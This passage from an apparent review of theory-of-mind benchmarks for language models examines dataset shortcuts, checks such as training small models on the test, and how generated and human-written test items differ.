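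Some of the earliest models tested on theory of mind stories relied too much on event order. Nematzadeh and colleagues trained small neural networks on template-generated stories, then inserted irrelevant sentences into the test stories, with a 10% chance of one before each original sentence. The insertions changed no answers, but one network's accuracy fell from 100% to 90% on the easier version of the dataset, so it had evidently learned something about where the useful sentences appear in a story.

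Word overlap is another common pattern. Shinoda and colleagues wrote a program that picks whichever option shares the most words with the question. It scored 36.8% on ToMATO, where guessing scores 25%. On questions that involve a false belief about what someone knows, it scored 46.3%, slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Sixteen studies and the checks they ran

Human checkers are good at finding incoherent stories and wrong answers, but not at noticing that the right option tends to share more words with the question. In *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, Soubki and Rambow (2025) use the term "machine validation" for checks for patterns that a model could exploit and a person would miss.

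To see how common these checks are, they searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, for work since 2020 on "theory of mind", and Google Scholar for "language model theory of mind". They kept papers that introduced tests designed specifically for theory of mind, and excluded papers that mainly proposed ways to improve models and tests of related abilities such as emotion recognition. This left 16 studies, including FANToM, OpenToM, BigToM, Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and ToMBench.

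Almost all of the studies checked for problems that people can spot. Roughly half discussed exploitable patterns at the design stage, but only six analysed the finished dataset for them. According to Soubki and Rambow, only Xu and colleagues, who built OpenToM, both identified and corrected such patterns.

Models beat people on at least one measure in five of the 16 studies: BigToM, MoToMQA, the tests by Strachan and colleagues, SimpleToM, and EPITOME, a collection of tasks from psychology experiments. None of the five carried out machine validation.

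This is suggestive, but it rests on few studies. If the six analyses had been spread at random across the 16 studies, there would be about a 6% chance (252/4,368) that none covered any of the five above-human studies. SimpleToM's place among the five is also a guess, because Soubki and Rambow had no human score for it. Excluding SimpleToM raises the chance to about 9%.

Some of the omissions may also be due to the small size of the tests. One of the main ways to carry out the check is to train a model on the questions, and MoToMQA, with 70 questions, and Strachan and colleagues' tests, with 105, have too few for that.

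### Training small models on the test

Soubki and Rambow ran this check themselves on two benchmarks with reported above-human scores and two without. They fine-tuned three small, old language models (BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5-base), which have 110 to 248 million parameters. For three of the benchmarks, they split the questions into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The fourth, Common-ToM, which is based on recorded spoken conversations, came with its own split. All the questions had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

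| Benchmark | Questions | BERT | GPT-2 | Flan-T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Is the character aware of a fact? | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SimpleToM | Was the character's action reasonable? | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SimpleToM | What will the character do next? | 96.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| BigToM | Initial belief omitted | 94.9% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| BigToM | Initial belief stated | 83.3% | 97.1% | 97.9% |
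| Common-ToM | All | 58.2% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| FANToM | Yes or no | 64.9% | 66.1% | 66.4% |
| FANToM | Choice of two statements | 48.8% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the scores are 97–100% on SimpleToM, 93–97% on BigToM, 61% on Common-ToM and 49–66% on FANToM. BERT is not thought to have much social understanding, so near-perfect scores are a warning sign. Soubki and Rambow suggest that either SimpleToM and BigToM are much easier than the other benchmarks, or models tested zero-shot are exploiting spurious patterns in them. They conclude that the two benchmarks are easier, probably because of such patterns.

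The likely pattern in *SimpleToM* is that each kind of question always has the same answer. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) had language models write two-sentence stories in which a character is always unaware of something important. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles that contains mouldy chips and walks to the supermarket checkout. The first question is whether she is aware of the mould, and by design the answer is always no. A later question states that she paid for the chips and asks whether that was reasonable, and the answer is always yes. BERT can therefore score 100% on both kinds by learning one answer to each, without reading the stories.

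But a model that has not trained on SimpleToM has not learned this pattern. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on whether the action was reasonable, although always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. Most of the 21 models that Gu and colleagues tested also scored below 50%, so the zero-shot models are plainly not using the pattern on these questions. Their high scores on the awareness question (95.6% for GPT-4o) are harder to interpret, because a general tendency to answer that people don't know things would produce the same result, as it apparently did for LLaMA2 on the faux pas test.

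BigToM is a less clear case. Its stories often state outright whether the character noticed the important event, wording that Gu and colleagues criticise as unnatural. A small model could learn that "does not notice" means the character keeps the old belief. This rule is simple, but unlike "choose the option mentioned first", it is also correct reasoning about beliefs. BERT's score may therefore show only that the task is regular enough to learn from a few thousand examples.

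BERT may also have benefited from how Soubki and Rambow split the data. They kept all the questions about each SimpleToM story together in either the training or the test set, but they don't describe doing the same for BigToM, which has 25 versions of each story. If they split BigToM at random, the small models were trained on other versions of the stories they were tested on.

Soubki and Rambow acknowledge that a poor score from a small model does not show that a dataset is free of spurious patterns. People score only 80% on Common-ToM, so some of its answers may be debatable, and a model cannot reliably learn to predict debatable answers. Full FANToM conversations can run to more than 1,000 tokens, but the small models could take in at most 512. If Soubki and Rambow used the full conversations, the models may never have received the relevant part.

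### Searching for simple rules

A year later, FANToM failed a different check. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) showed a language model sample questions and answers from each of eight datasets and asked it to suggest shortcuts. They turned each suggestion into a small program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat both guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points and the result was statistically significant. The five-item test at the start of this section would also fail, because the first-mentioned rule beats guessing by 50 points and a guesser would get all five right only 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031).

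The researchers also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an option, predicted the right answer. Four of the eight datasets failed at least one of the two checks:

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when one particular character in the question leaves | 95% |
| ExploreToM | For rooms, name the only or most prominent one; for containers, name the last one mentioned | 87% |
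| ToMi | If the question says "really" or "now", name the last container | 100% of those questions |
| ToMi | If it says "beginning", name the first container | 98% of those questions |
| FANToM | If asked whether someone knows a fact, say yes if their name appears in the relevant excerpt | 85% of those questions |

A model can use the two ToMi rules to answer the control questions about where an object is or was, but those questions were never meant to require theory of mind. The rules are a problem mainly when someone averages the control questions with the belief questions and presents the result as a theory of mind score.

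The Hi-ToM rule is more serious because it is close to the method Hi-ToM's program uses to work out the answers to questions of any order. Zhong and colleagues became suspicious when a model they had trained scored over 95% on third- and fourth-order questions but 89.5% on easier ones. The rule gets 99% of those higher-order questions right.

To find out what models learn from such data, Zhong and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on ExploreToM. The larger model's score rose from 62% to about 95% on ExploreToM but fell from 44% to about 34% on Hi-ToM. Sclar and colleagues' Llama model, by contrast, had improved on Hi-ToM after training on ExploreToM, so ExploreToM evidently doesn't always teach habits that hurt performance elsewhere. The two teams used different models and training set-ups.

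A model gains little from learning to reason if a simple rule can solve the test, so Zhong and colleagues' results also help explain why Lu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning often did as well as reinforcement learning with written reasoning. Both methods scored about 95% on ExploreToM. On OpenToM, which had passed the rule search, reinforcement learning scored 89% and supervised fine-tuning scored 83%.

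### Human-written and model-generated tests

One might expect the tests with telltale patterns to be the ones that language models wrote. Soubki and Rambow looked for a connection between the source of a test and how well models did on it, and saw no sign of a strong one. They don't report a correlation, but they do list the best zero-shot score from each study, which makes a rough comparison possible:

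| Model-generated | Best score | Human-written | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | 89.5% | MoToMQA | 88.6% |
| BigToM | 84.5% | Strachan and colleagues | 88.2% |
| ExploreToM | 74.0% | ToMBench | 74.7% |
| OpenToM | 52.8% | Shapira and colleagues' altered stories | 70.0% |
| MMToM-QA | 46.7% | EPITOME | 58.9% |
| FANToM | 26.6% | FauxPas-EAI | 40.0% |
| **Mean** | **62%** | **Mean** | **70%** |

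In these figures, models scored about eight points lower on average on the model-generated tests. I would not conclude that generated tests are harder, because the scores within each column vary by far more than eight points.

The scores also come from models of very different ability. EPITOME's score comes from davinci-002, while SimpleToM's comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to reason step by step. The FANToM score dates from 2023. Replacing that score alone with GPT-5.5's 67.4%, from the re-run in *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, would raise the model-generated mean to 69%. Newer models would presumably do better on the other tests too.

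The tests also differ in scoring. FANToM and FauxPas-EAI give credit only when a whole group of questions is answered correctly, and OpenToM's figure is an F1 score rather than a percentage of correct answers. ToMBench has four options per question, while most of the others have two. If all of a model's wrong answers come from random guessing, 74.7% on a four-option test is equivalent to about 83% on a two-option test.

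The result also depends on how the benchmarks are grouped. SocialIQa, which crowdworkers wrote, has a best zero-shot score of 42%, and counting it as human-written lowers the mean for human-written benchmarks to 66%.

Shinoda and colleagues made a more direct comparison by looking for words that appear in right answers more or less often than chance would predict. Suppose a word appears in 40 options of a four-option test, and 20 of those options are correct. Chance predicts ten, so

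z = (0.50 − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40) ≈ 3.7

A word counted as biased if its z value was at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. Biased words made up 1.2% of the vocabulary in the answer options of the model-generated ToMATO, 3.3% in SocialIQa, 4.5% in FANToM and 6.0% in the human-written ToMBench.

These differences may not mean much, because about 5% of common words would cross that threshold by chance, while a word that appears only once cannot cross it. The percentages therefore depend partly on the size of the dataset and how often it repeats words. But there is good reason to expect ToMATO to do well, because its right and wrong options are all thoughts by the same character and so come from the same process. Someone who deliberately writes wrong options may write them differently from the right ones, and Shinoda and colleagues cite evidence that such options tend to be shorter. How a team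 creates the wrong options may therefore matter more than whether a person or a machine wrote the story.

### How to check a benchmark

Soubki and Rambow recommend that benchmark builders consider how a model could do well without theory of mind before creating any stories. Builders can then add irrelevant sentences, ask the same question in several ways, and include variations that expose a model's biases. Once the dataset is complete, they should always train a simple model on it. If that model does surprisingly well, they should look for the cause, for instance by measuring word overlap or examining the model's internal workings, and revise the design if necessary.

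A trained baseline can show that a benchmark may have a flaw, but not what the flaw is. Withholding the story is a more specific test. If a model can still choose the right answer from the question and options alone, the item doesn't test whether the model understood the story. On SimpleToM, this test would immediately reveal that the answers are fixed.

Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026) checked for such patterns in *MuSeToM*, a benchmark that adapts stories from BigToM and OpenToM to ask whether a new piece of evidence should change someone's mind. A character who believes that her cappuccino contains oat milk should reconsider if it tastes of almonds, but not just because a carton of almond milk is nearby. When Chan and colleagues removed the story and the character's prior belief, leaving only the evidence, both models they tested did worse, as they should. But a simple classifier that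 saw only the wording of the evidence still reached 67.8% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The wording therefore gives away part of the answer, though Chan and colleagues note that this does not show that language models use it.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a pattern by comparing its scores on items where the pattern gives the right answer with its scores on items where it doesn't. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind, using stories about the colours of objects. One model with three billion parameters scored 94% when a story mentioned only one colour, so that copying it was enough. When a story mentioned two colours, the model scored 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it tended to give the object's real colour instead of the one the character believed it to be.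 The experiment also varied the order of the clauses to catch models that repeat the last colour mentioned.

Paired items with opposite answers can catch patterns that nobody has thought of. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 make small changes to stories from OpenToM and ToMATO, such as replacing "like" with "dislike", so that the right answer changed. On OpenToM, the supervised fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 83% to 66%. Out of 100 pairs, it would get 17 originals wrong, so at least 49 of its 66 correct rewrites must be paired with originals it also got right. It therefore got the rewrite right for at least 59% of the originals it had answered correctly. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, the minimum is 79%.

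Both datasets had passed the rule search, so the drop suggests that the search missed something. But when Zhong and colleagues inspected the remaining errors of the model trained with reinforcement learning, they found that most came from rewritten stories with no clear right answer.

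## How generated scenarios differ from real social situations

A benchmark can be free of leaked items and telltale patterns and still give the wrong idea of how a model would deal with people. Critics of synthetic data often put this as a complaint that the stories are artificial, but as with Thorndike's cats, the complaint is only useful if it names what is missing. One way to find out is to write the same situation twice. Here it is in the style of a generated story:

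> Rosa puts her mother's house key in the bowl and leaves for work. While she is out, Emil moves the key to the drawer. Rosa does not see him move it. Where does Rosa think the key is?

And here is how it might sound if someone had recorded Rosa phoning Emil that evening:

> "Is the key still, um, it's not in the bowl." "No, it's where it was." "I just said, it isn't." "Where it was *before*. Before your mum came." "Oh. I thought you were giving that back to her." "I said I might." "Right. No, fine."

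The story has one question with one answer, the bowl. In the phone call, Emil means the drawer when he says "where it was", and Rosa thinks he means the bowl. They also disagree about whether he promised to return the key, and a reader can't tell whose memory is right. Rosa's "fine" could mean she is annoyed, or only that she doesn't want to discuss it on the phone.

| | Generated story | Phone call | What researchers could measure |
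|---|---|---|---|
| Why beliefs differ | Rosa was out | Misunderstanding and disagreement | Share of false beliefs that come from someone's absence |
| Who supplies the facts | A narrator gives them all | Nobody mentions the drawer | Share of the necessary facts that the text states |
| How clear mental states are | Rosa thinks "bowl" | Rosa may be annoyed | Readers' agreement before anyone removes doubtful items |
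| Repair, history and stakes | None | Emil rewords his answer; the mother's visit; a possible broken promise | Corrections and references to earlier events per conversation |
| The model's role | Observer | Observer, unless it has to reply to Rosa | Whether its answer affects what happens next |

Few generated benchmarks differ from real life in all five ways. For example, characters in ToMATO misread each other's feelings, and those in DynToM appear in several connected scenes. FANToM has no narrator, but its characters still lack information because they leave the conversation at scripted points.

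The clarity of mental states is hard to measure. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the main characters of short stories into transparent ones, whose thoughts and motives are clear to the reader, and opaque ones. Experts who labelled 100 stories for this and seven similar distinctions agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

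Benchmark builders also tend to discard items on which people disagree. They need to do this to get a reliable answer key, but it removes situations where a person's state of mind is unclear. Builders who start from recorded conversations face the same problem.

### Turning a scene into text

Children who take the Sally-Anne test watch dolls, while a language model reads a description. The popcorn story's line about smell and taste showed that a written detail can steer the reader. Hu and colleagues explain this with an idea that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, that people expect a speaker to have a reason for saying something. Every detail in a written scene seems at least somewhat relevant, whereas someone watching a scene chooses what to pay attention to.

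Hardly anyone would write "Rosa does not see him move it," for example, except to set up a mistake, whereas in a film her absence would be one fact among many. A model that has learned this writing convention has an advantage on ordinary false-belief stories but may fail on altered ones.

Hu and colleagues add that a model may assign a low probability to a description of a common event because people seldom write about it. Like models, people read too much into irrelevant details, but they may be better at stopping themselves when they know they are taking a test. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and Hu and colleagues admit that one of their examples is contrived.

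*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) presents a benchmark of implied meaning. Each item gives an everyday question, a situation in which someone asks it, and five things the speaker might mean. In one item, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to turn down the volume. A model chose the answer that the parent was apologizing for not considering the child's love of music, apparently because it gave too much weight to "sheepish".

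Arai and Ren found this kind of error repeatedly, along with a tendency to assume hostile intentions. On 400 difficult items, the best of twelve models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, against 88% for people. Arai and Ren chose these items partly because models and people disagreed on them, so the gap would be smaller on a random sample. The models date from 2025 or earlier. DRInQ doesn't test false beliefs, but working out what a speaker intends is close enough to theory of mind for the errors to be relevant.

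### The model as an observer

Wang and colleagues object that theory of mind tests make the test-taker a bystander. They cite Quesque and Rossetti's review, in which 17 of 23 classic measures for people did so, and Ma and colleagues' survey, in which 12 of 21 papers on language models did. Only three of the 21 had the model take an active part.

In conversation, people often misread each other at first and then use the reply to correct themselves. If Rosa asked an assistant about the key, it could sensibly reply, "Before when?", but a multiple-choice test has no way to credit that response. Wang and colleagues suggest counting how many turns a system needs to reach the right conclusion and tracking whether its inferences improve with user feedback.

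Wang and colleagues also question who decides what a good result is. In most benchmark research, people write items, check them or provide a baseline score, but nobody asks users what they want. Users might find it intrusive if an assistant guessed their thoughts too accurately, and they may not need a navigation app to be sensitive to their moods. They therefore want user studies to determine which abilities benchmarks should measure. This is good advice for testing products, but whether a model can represent a false belief doesn't depend on whether users want it to.

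Their paper describes the usual scenarios as third-person, static and synthetic, but these problems can occur separately. Common-ToM, for instance, uses recorded speech, but the model still only answers questions about it. A generated scenario can also give the model a role to play.

### One author for every character

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024, *Is this the real life?*) tested what happens when one model writes both sides of a conversation. They used Sotopia, a simulated environment in which characters have private goals and secrets. In "script" mode, a single model had all the information about both characters and wrote the whole conversation. In "agents" mode, two copies of the model each played one character and had only that character's information. The researchers ran 450 conversations per mode with each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-4 scored how well the characters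 achieved their goals, and it gave the scripts significantly higher scores.

In a bargaining task, the characters reached a deal in 94% of the scripts but only 30% of the agents' conversations. In another task, two strangers at a party, each with a private list of friends, had to find out whether they had a friend in common. The mutual friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the average script, but 39% of the way through the average conversation between agents. The model writing the script could see both lists, so it could have a character mention the right person almost immediately.

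Human judges nevertheless found the scripts more natural, probably in part because the agents were so wordy. Selecting benchmark conversations by naturalness ratings is therefore a problem, because raters may prefer the ones in which characters know too much. BigToM's good ratings from human participants do not rule out this kind of flaw either.

Zhou and colleagues also tested agents that could see each other's goals and secrets. These agents did about as well as the scripts in the mutual-friend task but still did worse in bargaining, so access to information doesn't fully explain the scripts' success there. A model that writes both parts also seems to make the characters too agreeable. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts, its agents reached deals 93% of the time but hardly improved at finding mutual friends.

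These were simulations with models that are now old, and they did not test theory of mind. They are still relevant to benchmarks such as FANToM, in which one model wrote every speaker's lines. Similarly, in ToMATO, misunderstandings were more common when the two models couldn't see each other's thoughts. But we can't tell from the 94% and 30% figures how often real people would reach a deal, so the agents' conversations may be unrealistic too.

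### Comparing stories by people and models

Arai and Ren had 16 people do the same writing task as GPT-4o. Each writer received a question and an intention, and had to describe a situation in which the question would convey that intention. For each of 64 such pairs, three people described a situation and explained what the speaker would mean by the question, which gave 192 human examples to compare with GPT-4o's.

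One pair combined the question "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" with the intention "to insult". In the human-written scenario, a husband asks his wife this after a failed attempt at a nice meal. In GPT-4o's scenario, an adult child asks it "mockingly" after seeing a parent's messy dining area.

Judges more often found GPT-4o's situations novel (37% of cases, against 22% for human-written ones, with no clear preference in 40%). Its situations also made the speaker's intention clearer. The word "mockingly" in GPT-4o's example leaves little doubt that the child means to insult the parent, while the husband in the human-written example could be trying to console his wife. However, human-written situations scored higher on whether a reader would infer the exact message the writer had in mind. GPT-4o's intended message was that the parent can't manage the house, which a reader might not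 conclude from a messy dining area.

Arai and Ren had told the human writers to make the speaker's intention obvious, so both sets of examples were written for a test rather than drawn from real life.

A model can write more surprising situations than a person does and still produce a repetitive collection. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories that people and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, wrote from the same 44 prompts, taken from an online forum for amateur writers. Each comparison tested which of two stories had a narrative more similar to a reference story. For most of the larger models, a second story by the same model was the more similar one 80–90% of the time. When a human reference was compared with one human story and one model story, the human story was more similar only 30.8% of the time, so human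 stories usually resembled a model's story more than each other.

An automated method made these judgements and agreed with human annotators on 82% of a sample of 100 comparisons. Telling the models what to avoid, or making their word choices more random, did little to increase variety. A benchmark with thousands of generated stories may therefore cover fewer distinct situations than its size suggests. D K and Hatzel let the models choose the plots, so the effect is probably smaller where a program varies the plot, as in OpenToM.

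*Humans vs Vision-Language Models* (Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares stories that people and five models wrote for the same 60 image sequences. On a combined measure of coherence, people scored 0.50 and the models between 0.32 and 0.46. The human stories returned to a smaller set of people and things and more often linked their parts by cause, while most of the models relied heavily on order in time. The difference in causal links could matter for theory of mind, since explaining why someone did something often means saying what they wanted or believed.

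The scores are limited evidence, partly because the models' stories averaged 177 words and the human ones 76, which may have affected how many people and things they mentioned. The combined measure also treats frequent changes of topic as a sign of coherence, which is debatable. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that with longer instructions, the stories were closer in length, and people scored 0.48 and the best model 0.46.

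Lappin, who also worked on the original study, reports a much larger difference in perplexity. With the short instructions, the perplexity of one of the models, Qwen3-VL, was 13.58 on the human stories and between 3.12 and 4.31 on the other models' stories. It isn't surprising that language models predict each other's writing well, but it matters for benchmarks whether this also makes generated items easier.

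### Valid items that are too easy

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested this with two human-written reading-comprehension benchmarks, CondaQA, which is about negation, and DROP, which is about quantities. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and altered versions of existing material, and repeatedly refined the instructions until most of the questions were valid. In blind comparisons, other researchers in the field often preferred the generated items to the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues then tested five models on both versions. The CondaQA scores below are the percentage of correct answers, and the DROP scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100.

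| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions. GPT-4o went from last place to first on CondaQA, although the ranking on DROP stayed the same. But on a stricter CondaQA score, which required correct answers for all four versions of a passage, Llama did worse on the generated material (36.4% against 51.2%). Based on the percentages, that score appears to cover only about 44 sets of passages, so some of these differences may be noise.

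The rough comparison of theory of mind benchmarks in the previous section gave no sign that generated tests are easier. Gill and colleagues' comparison concerns reading comprehension, but it is much better controlled because both versions used the same kinds of passage and followed the same guidelines. They found that expert reviewers can prefer a set of items without noticing that it is easier, and this is the finding most likely to apply to theory of mind tests. ExploreToM avoids easy items by searching for stories that models fail on, but Gill and colleagues warn that selecting for difficulty can produce unnatural text.

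### When artificial tasks are good enough

Psychologists deliberately made the Sally-Anne story simple, with two dolls and one marble, which limits the possible reasons for a wrong answer. By contrast, a model that misinterprets Rosa's phone call may have lost track of who is speaking, or not realised that "that" refers to the key. Hu and colleagues argue that tests meant to explain how models work should keep out such auxiliary demands and isolate the ability in question as far as possible. Real conversations also don't reliably contain a false belief that can be turned into a question with a checkable answer.

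This is a good defence when the claim is about what a model can do under favourable conditions, or about the difference between two versions of a story. If a model passes one version and fails the other, the artificial features they share can't alone explain the difference. Researchers can also add realistic features one at a time. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they changed only whether agents had access to each other's goals.

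The defence is much weaker when the claim is about how a model will treat people. A model asked "Where does Rosa think the key is?" can tell from the question that Rosa's belief matters and may be wrong. On the phone, Emil has to notice this himself. SimpleToM's results show how much that can matter, even though its stories are also artificial. GPT-4o was good at saying that characters were unaware of something, but usually failed to take this into account when judging their actions. Hu and colleagues accept that developers may need much more demanding tests for applications where mistakes could cause emotional or physical harm.

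The defence also doesn't help if the artificial format adds demands of its own, such as knowing ToM-bAbi's unstated rule that every container is transparent. A model that doesn't know this rule can answer wrongly even if it understands false beliefs.

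## Tests written by people, and tests built on fiction and film

A program that generates stories can only produce questions about things it tracks, such as who was in the room, but people who write stories by hand don't have this limit. In one ToMBench story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. The first question is how Mike probably feels, and the answer is "proud". The second is why he might feel guilty instead, and the answer is that his brother works very hard every day to pay for his lessons. The story doesn't mention this, so the reader has to recognise that it would explain the guilt.

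### Writing ToMBench

Chen and colleagues wrote ToMBench's 2,860 questions themselves, after psychologists trained them. They used no items from existing tests because models had probably seen those in training. GPT-4, for example, could produce the Sally-Anne story on request.

ToMBench began with eight established tests, including false-belief tasks, hints and faux pas, for which its developers wrote 934 stories with 2,470 questions. They then chose 31 abilities from a catalogue of those that psychologists have tested in young children. The eight tests covered 19 of these, so they wrote at least 20 questions for each of the other 12. Ideas for the stories came mainly from posts on Reddit, Twitter and the Chinese sites Zhihu and Weibo, such as replies to a question about hints people had picked up on.

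To check the questions, one writer answered all of another's, and the two discussed and reworded any they disagreed on. A third writer joined when they could not settle a question. Final agreement was 99.4%, but it was measured after these discussions, so it is weak evidence of how clear the questions are to anyone else. Twenty Chinese graduate students, who divided the questions among themselves, scored 85.4%.

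The gap between the writers' agreement and the students' scores is widest for stories about persuasion. The writers agreed on 95% of those answers, but the students chose the official answer only 70% of the time. A typical question is how someone could persuade a reluctant friend to come to the park, and reasonable people can disagree about that. The writers agreed on every question about what number a phrase such as "almost a third" implies, but the students scored only 75.5% on them.

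Chen and colleagues wrote their stories and questions in Chinese, had GPT-4 translate them into English, and checked every translation by hand. To avoid leaking the correct answers, they did not send them to GPT-4. The stories and questions still passed through OpenAI's servers before publication, a smaller version of the exposure that Li and Flanigan suspected with FOMC.

### The 2024 scores

The best model in the original study, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, scored 75.3%, about ten points below the students. It scored higher than the students' 86.8% on false beliefs, where the familiar format probably helped it.

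Chen and colleagues also tried a stricter score that gave credit for a story only if every answer about it was right. The students' score fell by 13.6 points and the models' scores by at least 20, which widened the gap between the students and the best model to 16.2 points. Some of the models' correct answers evidently didn't come from a consistent understanding of the story.

GPT-4 had great trouble with one of the twelve extra abilities. In the test, a robot called Tinklo lives on a space station with no plants and knows nothing about them. It sways from side to side and sometimes bends down, much as a flower sways or a person stoops to smell one. GPT-4 had to say what Tinklo might be imitating. Tinklo can't be imitating a sunflower or someone smelling a rose, because it has never heard of either, so the best answer is a robot bending to pick something up.

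People got 93.3% of these questions right, while two versions of GPT-4 got 26.7% and 3.3% in English. These percentages would fit a set of 30 questions, of which one version got eight right and the other got one. Guessing among four options would get seven or eight right, so the weaker version was not guessing. Something, presumably the description of flowers, led it to the wrong answers.

These models are now about three years old, so a benchmark from 2026 is a better guide to how current models perform, although people did not write most of it.

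### Who wrote CogToM

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 46 types of task and 8,513 entries in Chinese and English. A language model helped write the questions, although the benchmark could easily be mistaken for a human-written one because 49 people helped to check it. The research team adapted or wrote between five and ten groups of questions for each task, and GPT-5.1 expanded these to between 75 and 150. Team members reviewed the results, and 42 graduate students then answered the questions independently and flagged poor ones. Software translated the finished set into English, and people checked the translation.

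GPT-5.1 failed to expand two of CogToM's 46 tasks. One task is about the numbers that phrases imply. GPT-5.1 wrote usable stories for it but not usable numbers, so an expert went through more than a hundred stories and corrected the numbers. The other task is about imagining a scene from someone else's position. GPT-5.1 couldn't produce new items with the right structure, so the team used a script to swap different nouns into five examples, which makes that part of CogToM template-generated.

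Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1. The Llama 2 models of 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. On task types that earlier benchmarks had already used, the models answered the typical question correctly in 90–100% of attempts, even with the old models included in the average. If that carries over to ToMBench, models can probably now reach its human score of 85.4%.

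Gill and colleagues found that generated reading questions were easier than human-written ones even when experts liked them, and the questions here may be easier too. The team revised or discarded questions where GPT-5.1's answer differed from the students', which could favour GPT-5.1. Any advantage can't have been large, since the open model Qwen3-235B did about as well or better.

The new tasks were harder. Models did worst on questions about what someone else can perceive, with a median accuracy of about 20%, although the human annotators agreed on every answer. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on whether someone who has seen a thing knows about it, which children master before hidden emotions. Tong and colleagues infer that models imitate theory of mind by matching patterns in language. But the prompt told the models to reply with only the letter of an option, and they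 may have done poorly because they needed to work out the answer in steps.

### Crowd workers, psychologists and a private test

For Social IQa, crowd workers wrote about 38,000 multiple-choice questions on why people do things, how they feel and what they will do next. Some of the wrong options are right answers to a different question about the same situation, which makes them harder to spot from their wording alone. This may be why Shinoda and colleagues counted fewer telltale words in Social IQa than in ToMBench, although that measure has problems. Quality suffered at this scale, and people rated Social IQa's questions clearly below BigToM's generated ones.

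EPITOME instead gives six experiments from psychology to both models and people. Psychologists had already worked out what these experiments measure, which most benchmark builders have not done for their own tests. But because the experiments were published, descriptions of them may be in a model's training data. Even so, models did not do well on every experiment, and Chen and colleagues cite the models' poor results on the same kind of number phrases that caused trouble in ToMBench and CogToM.

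MoToMQA's writers keep its stories private. The benchmark has only 70 theory of mind questions about seven stories, so a model that misreads one story could get ten questions wrong.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the items | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | Researchers trained by psychologists | 2,860 questions | Eight well-known task types |
| Social IQa | Crowd workers | About 38,000 questions | Uneven quality |
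| EPITOME | Psychologists, for experiments | Six experiments | Published protocols |
| MoToMQA | Researchers | 70 questions | Outsiders can't check it |
| CogToM | Mostly GPT-5.1, from human examples | 8,513 entries | A tested model wrote and helped filter it |

### New wording, old plots

A person who writes a new story can be fairly sure that no model has trained on that exact text. This allowed Strachan and colleagues to compare published items with new ones. But the plot may still resemble stories in the training data. ToMBench's writers followed the definitions and examples in the psychology papers, as they had to in order to produce a valid false-belief task. About a quarter of the questions in ToMBench's eight main tests are false-belief questions. Stories inspired by Reddit posts may also describe situations from threads in a model's training data.

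Writing questions by hand is slow, so ToMBench has only 20 questions for some of the abilities it tests. If a model gets 15 of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 53% to 89%. That is too wide to tell a mediocre model from an excellent one, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

The stories also reflect their writers' culture. Cultures differ in what they consider tactless or take as a hint, and ToMBench's writers and human participants shared a background. Chen and colleagues cite research in which native Chinese and English speakers did about equally well on theory of mind tasks, so culture may have little effect on people's scores. The models' scores differed significantly between the Chinese and English versions, although the questions were meant to be identical. Translation errors, or different amounts of training data in the two languages,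 could explain the difference.

Chen and colleagues released ToMBench online in 2024, so later models may have trained on its questions and answers. A high score from a 2026 model would therefore be weaker evidence of theory of mind than GPT-4's 75.3% was.

### Questions about characters in novels

A test character like Mike the pianist appears in a single sentence, while a character in a novel has a family, a temper and several hundred pages of history. Novelists also don't write their books as test items. This brings fiction closer to everyday life, where people judge a friend's remark by what they know of the friend. Reading about a character still differs from meeting someone, because an author invents the character's mind and usually leaves enough clues for readers to follow it.

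People who use reading apps already underline passages and comment on them, perhaps to explain Mrs Bennet's real motives in *Pride and Prejudice*. In *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned such comments into CharToM-QA, a benchmark of 1,035 questions about 20 classic novels.

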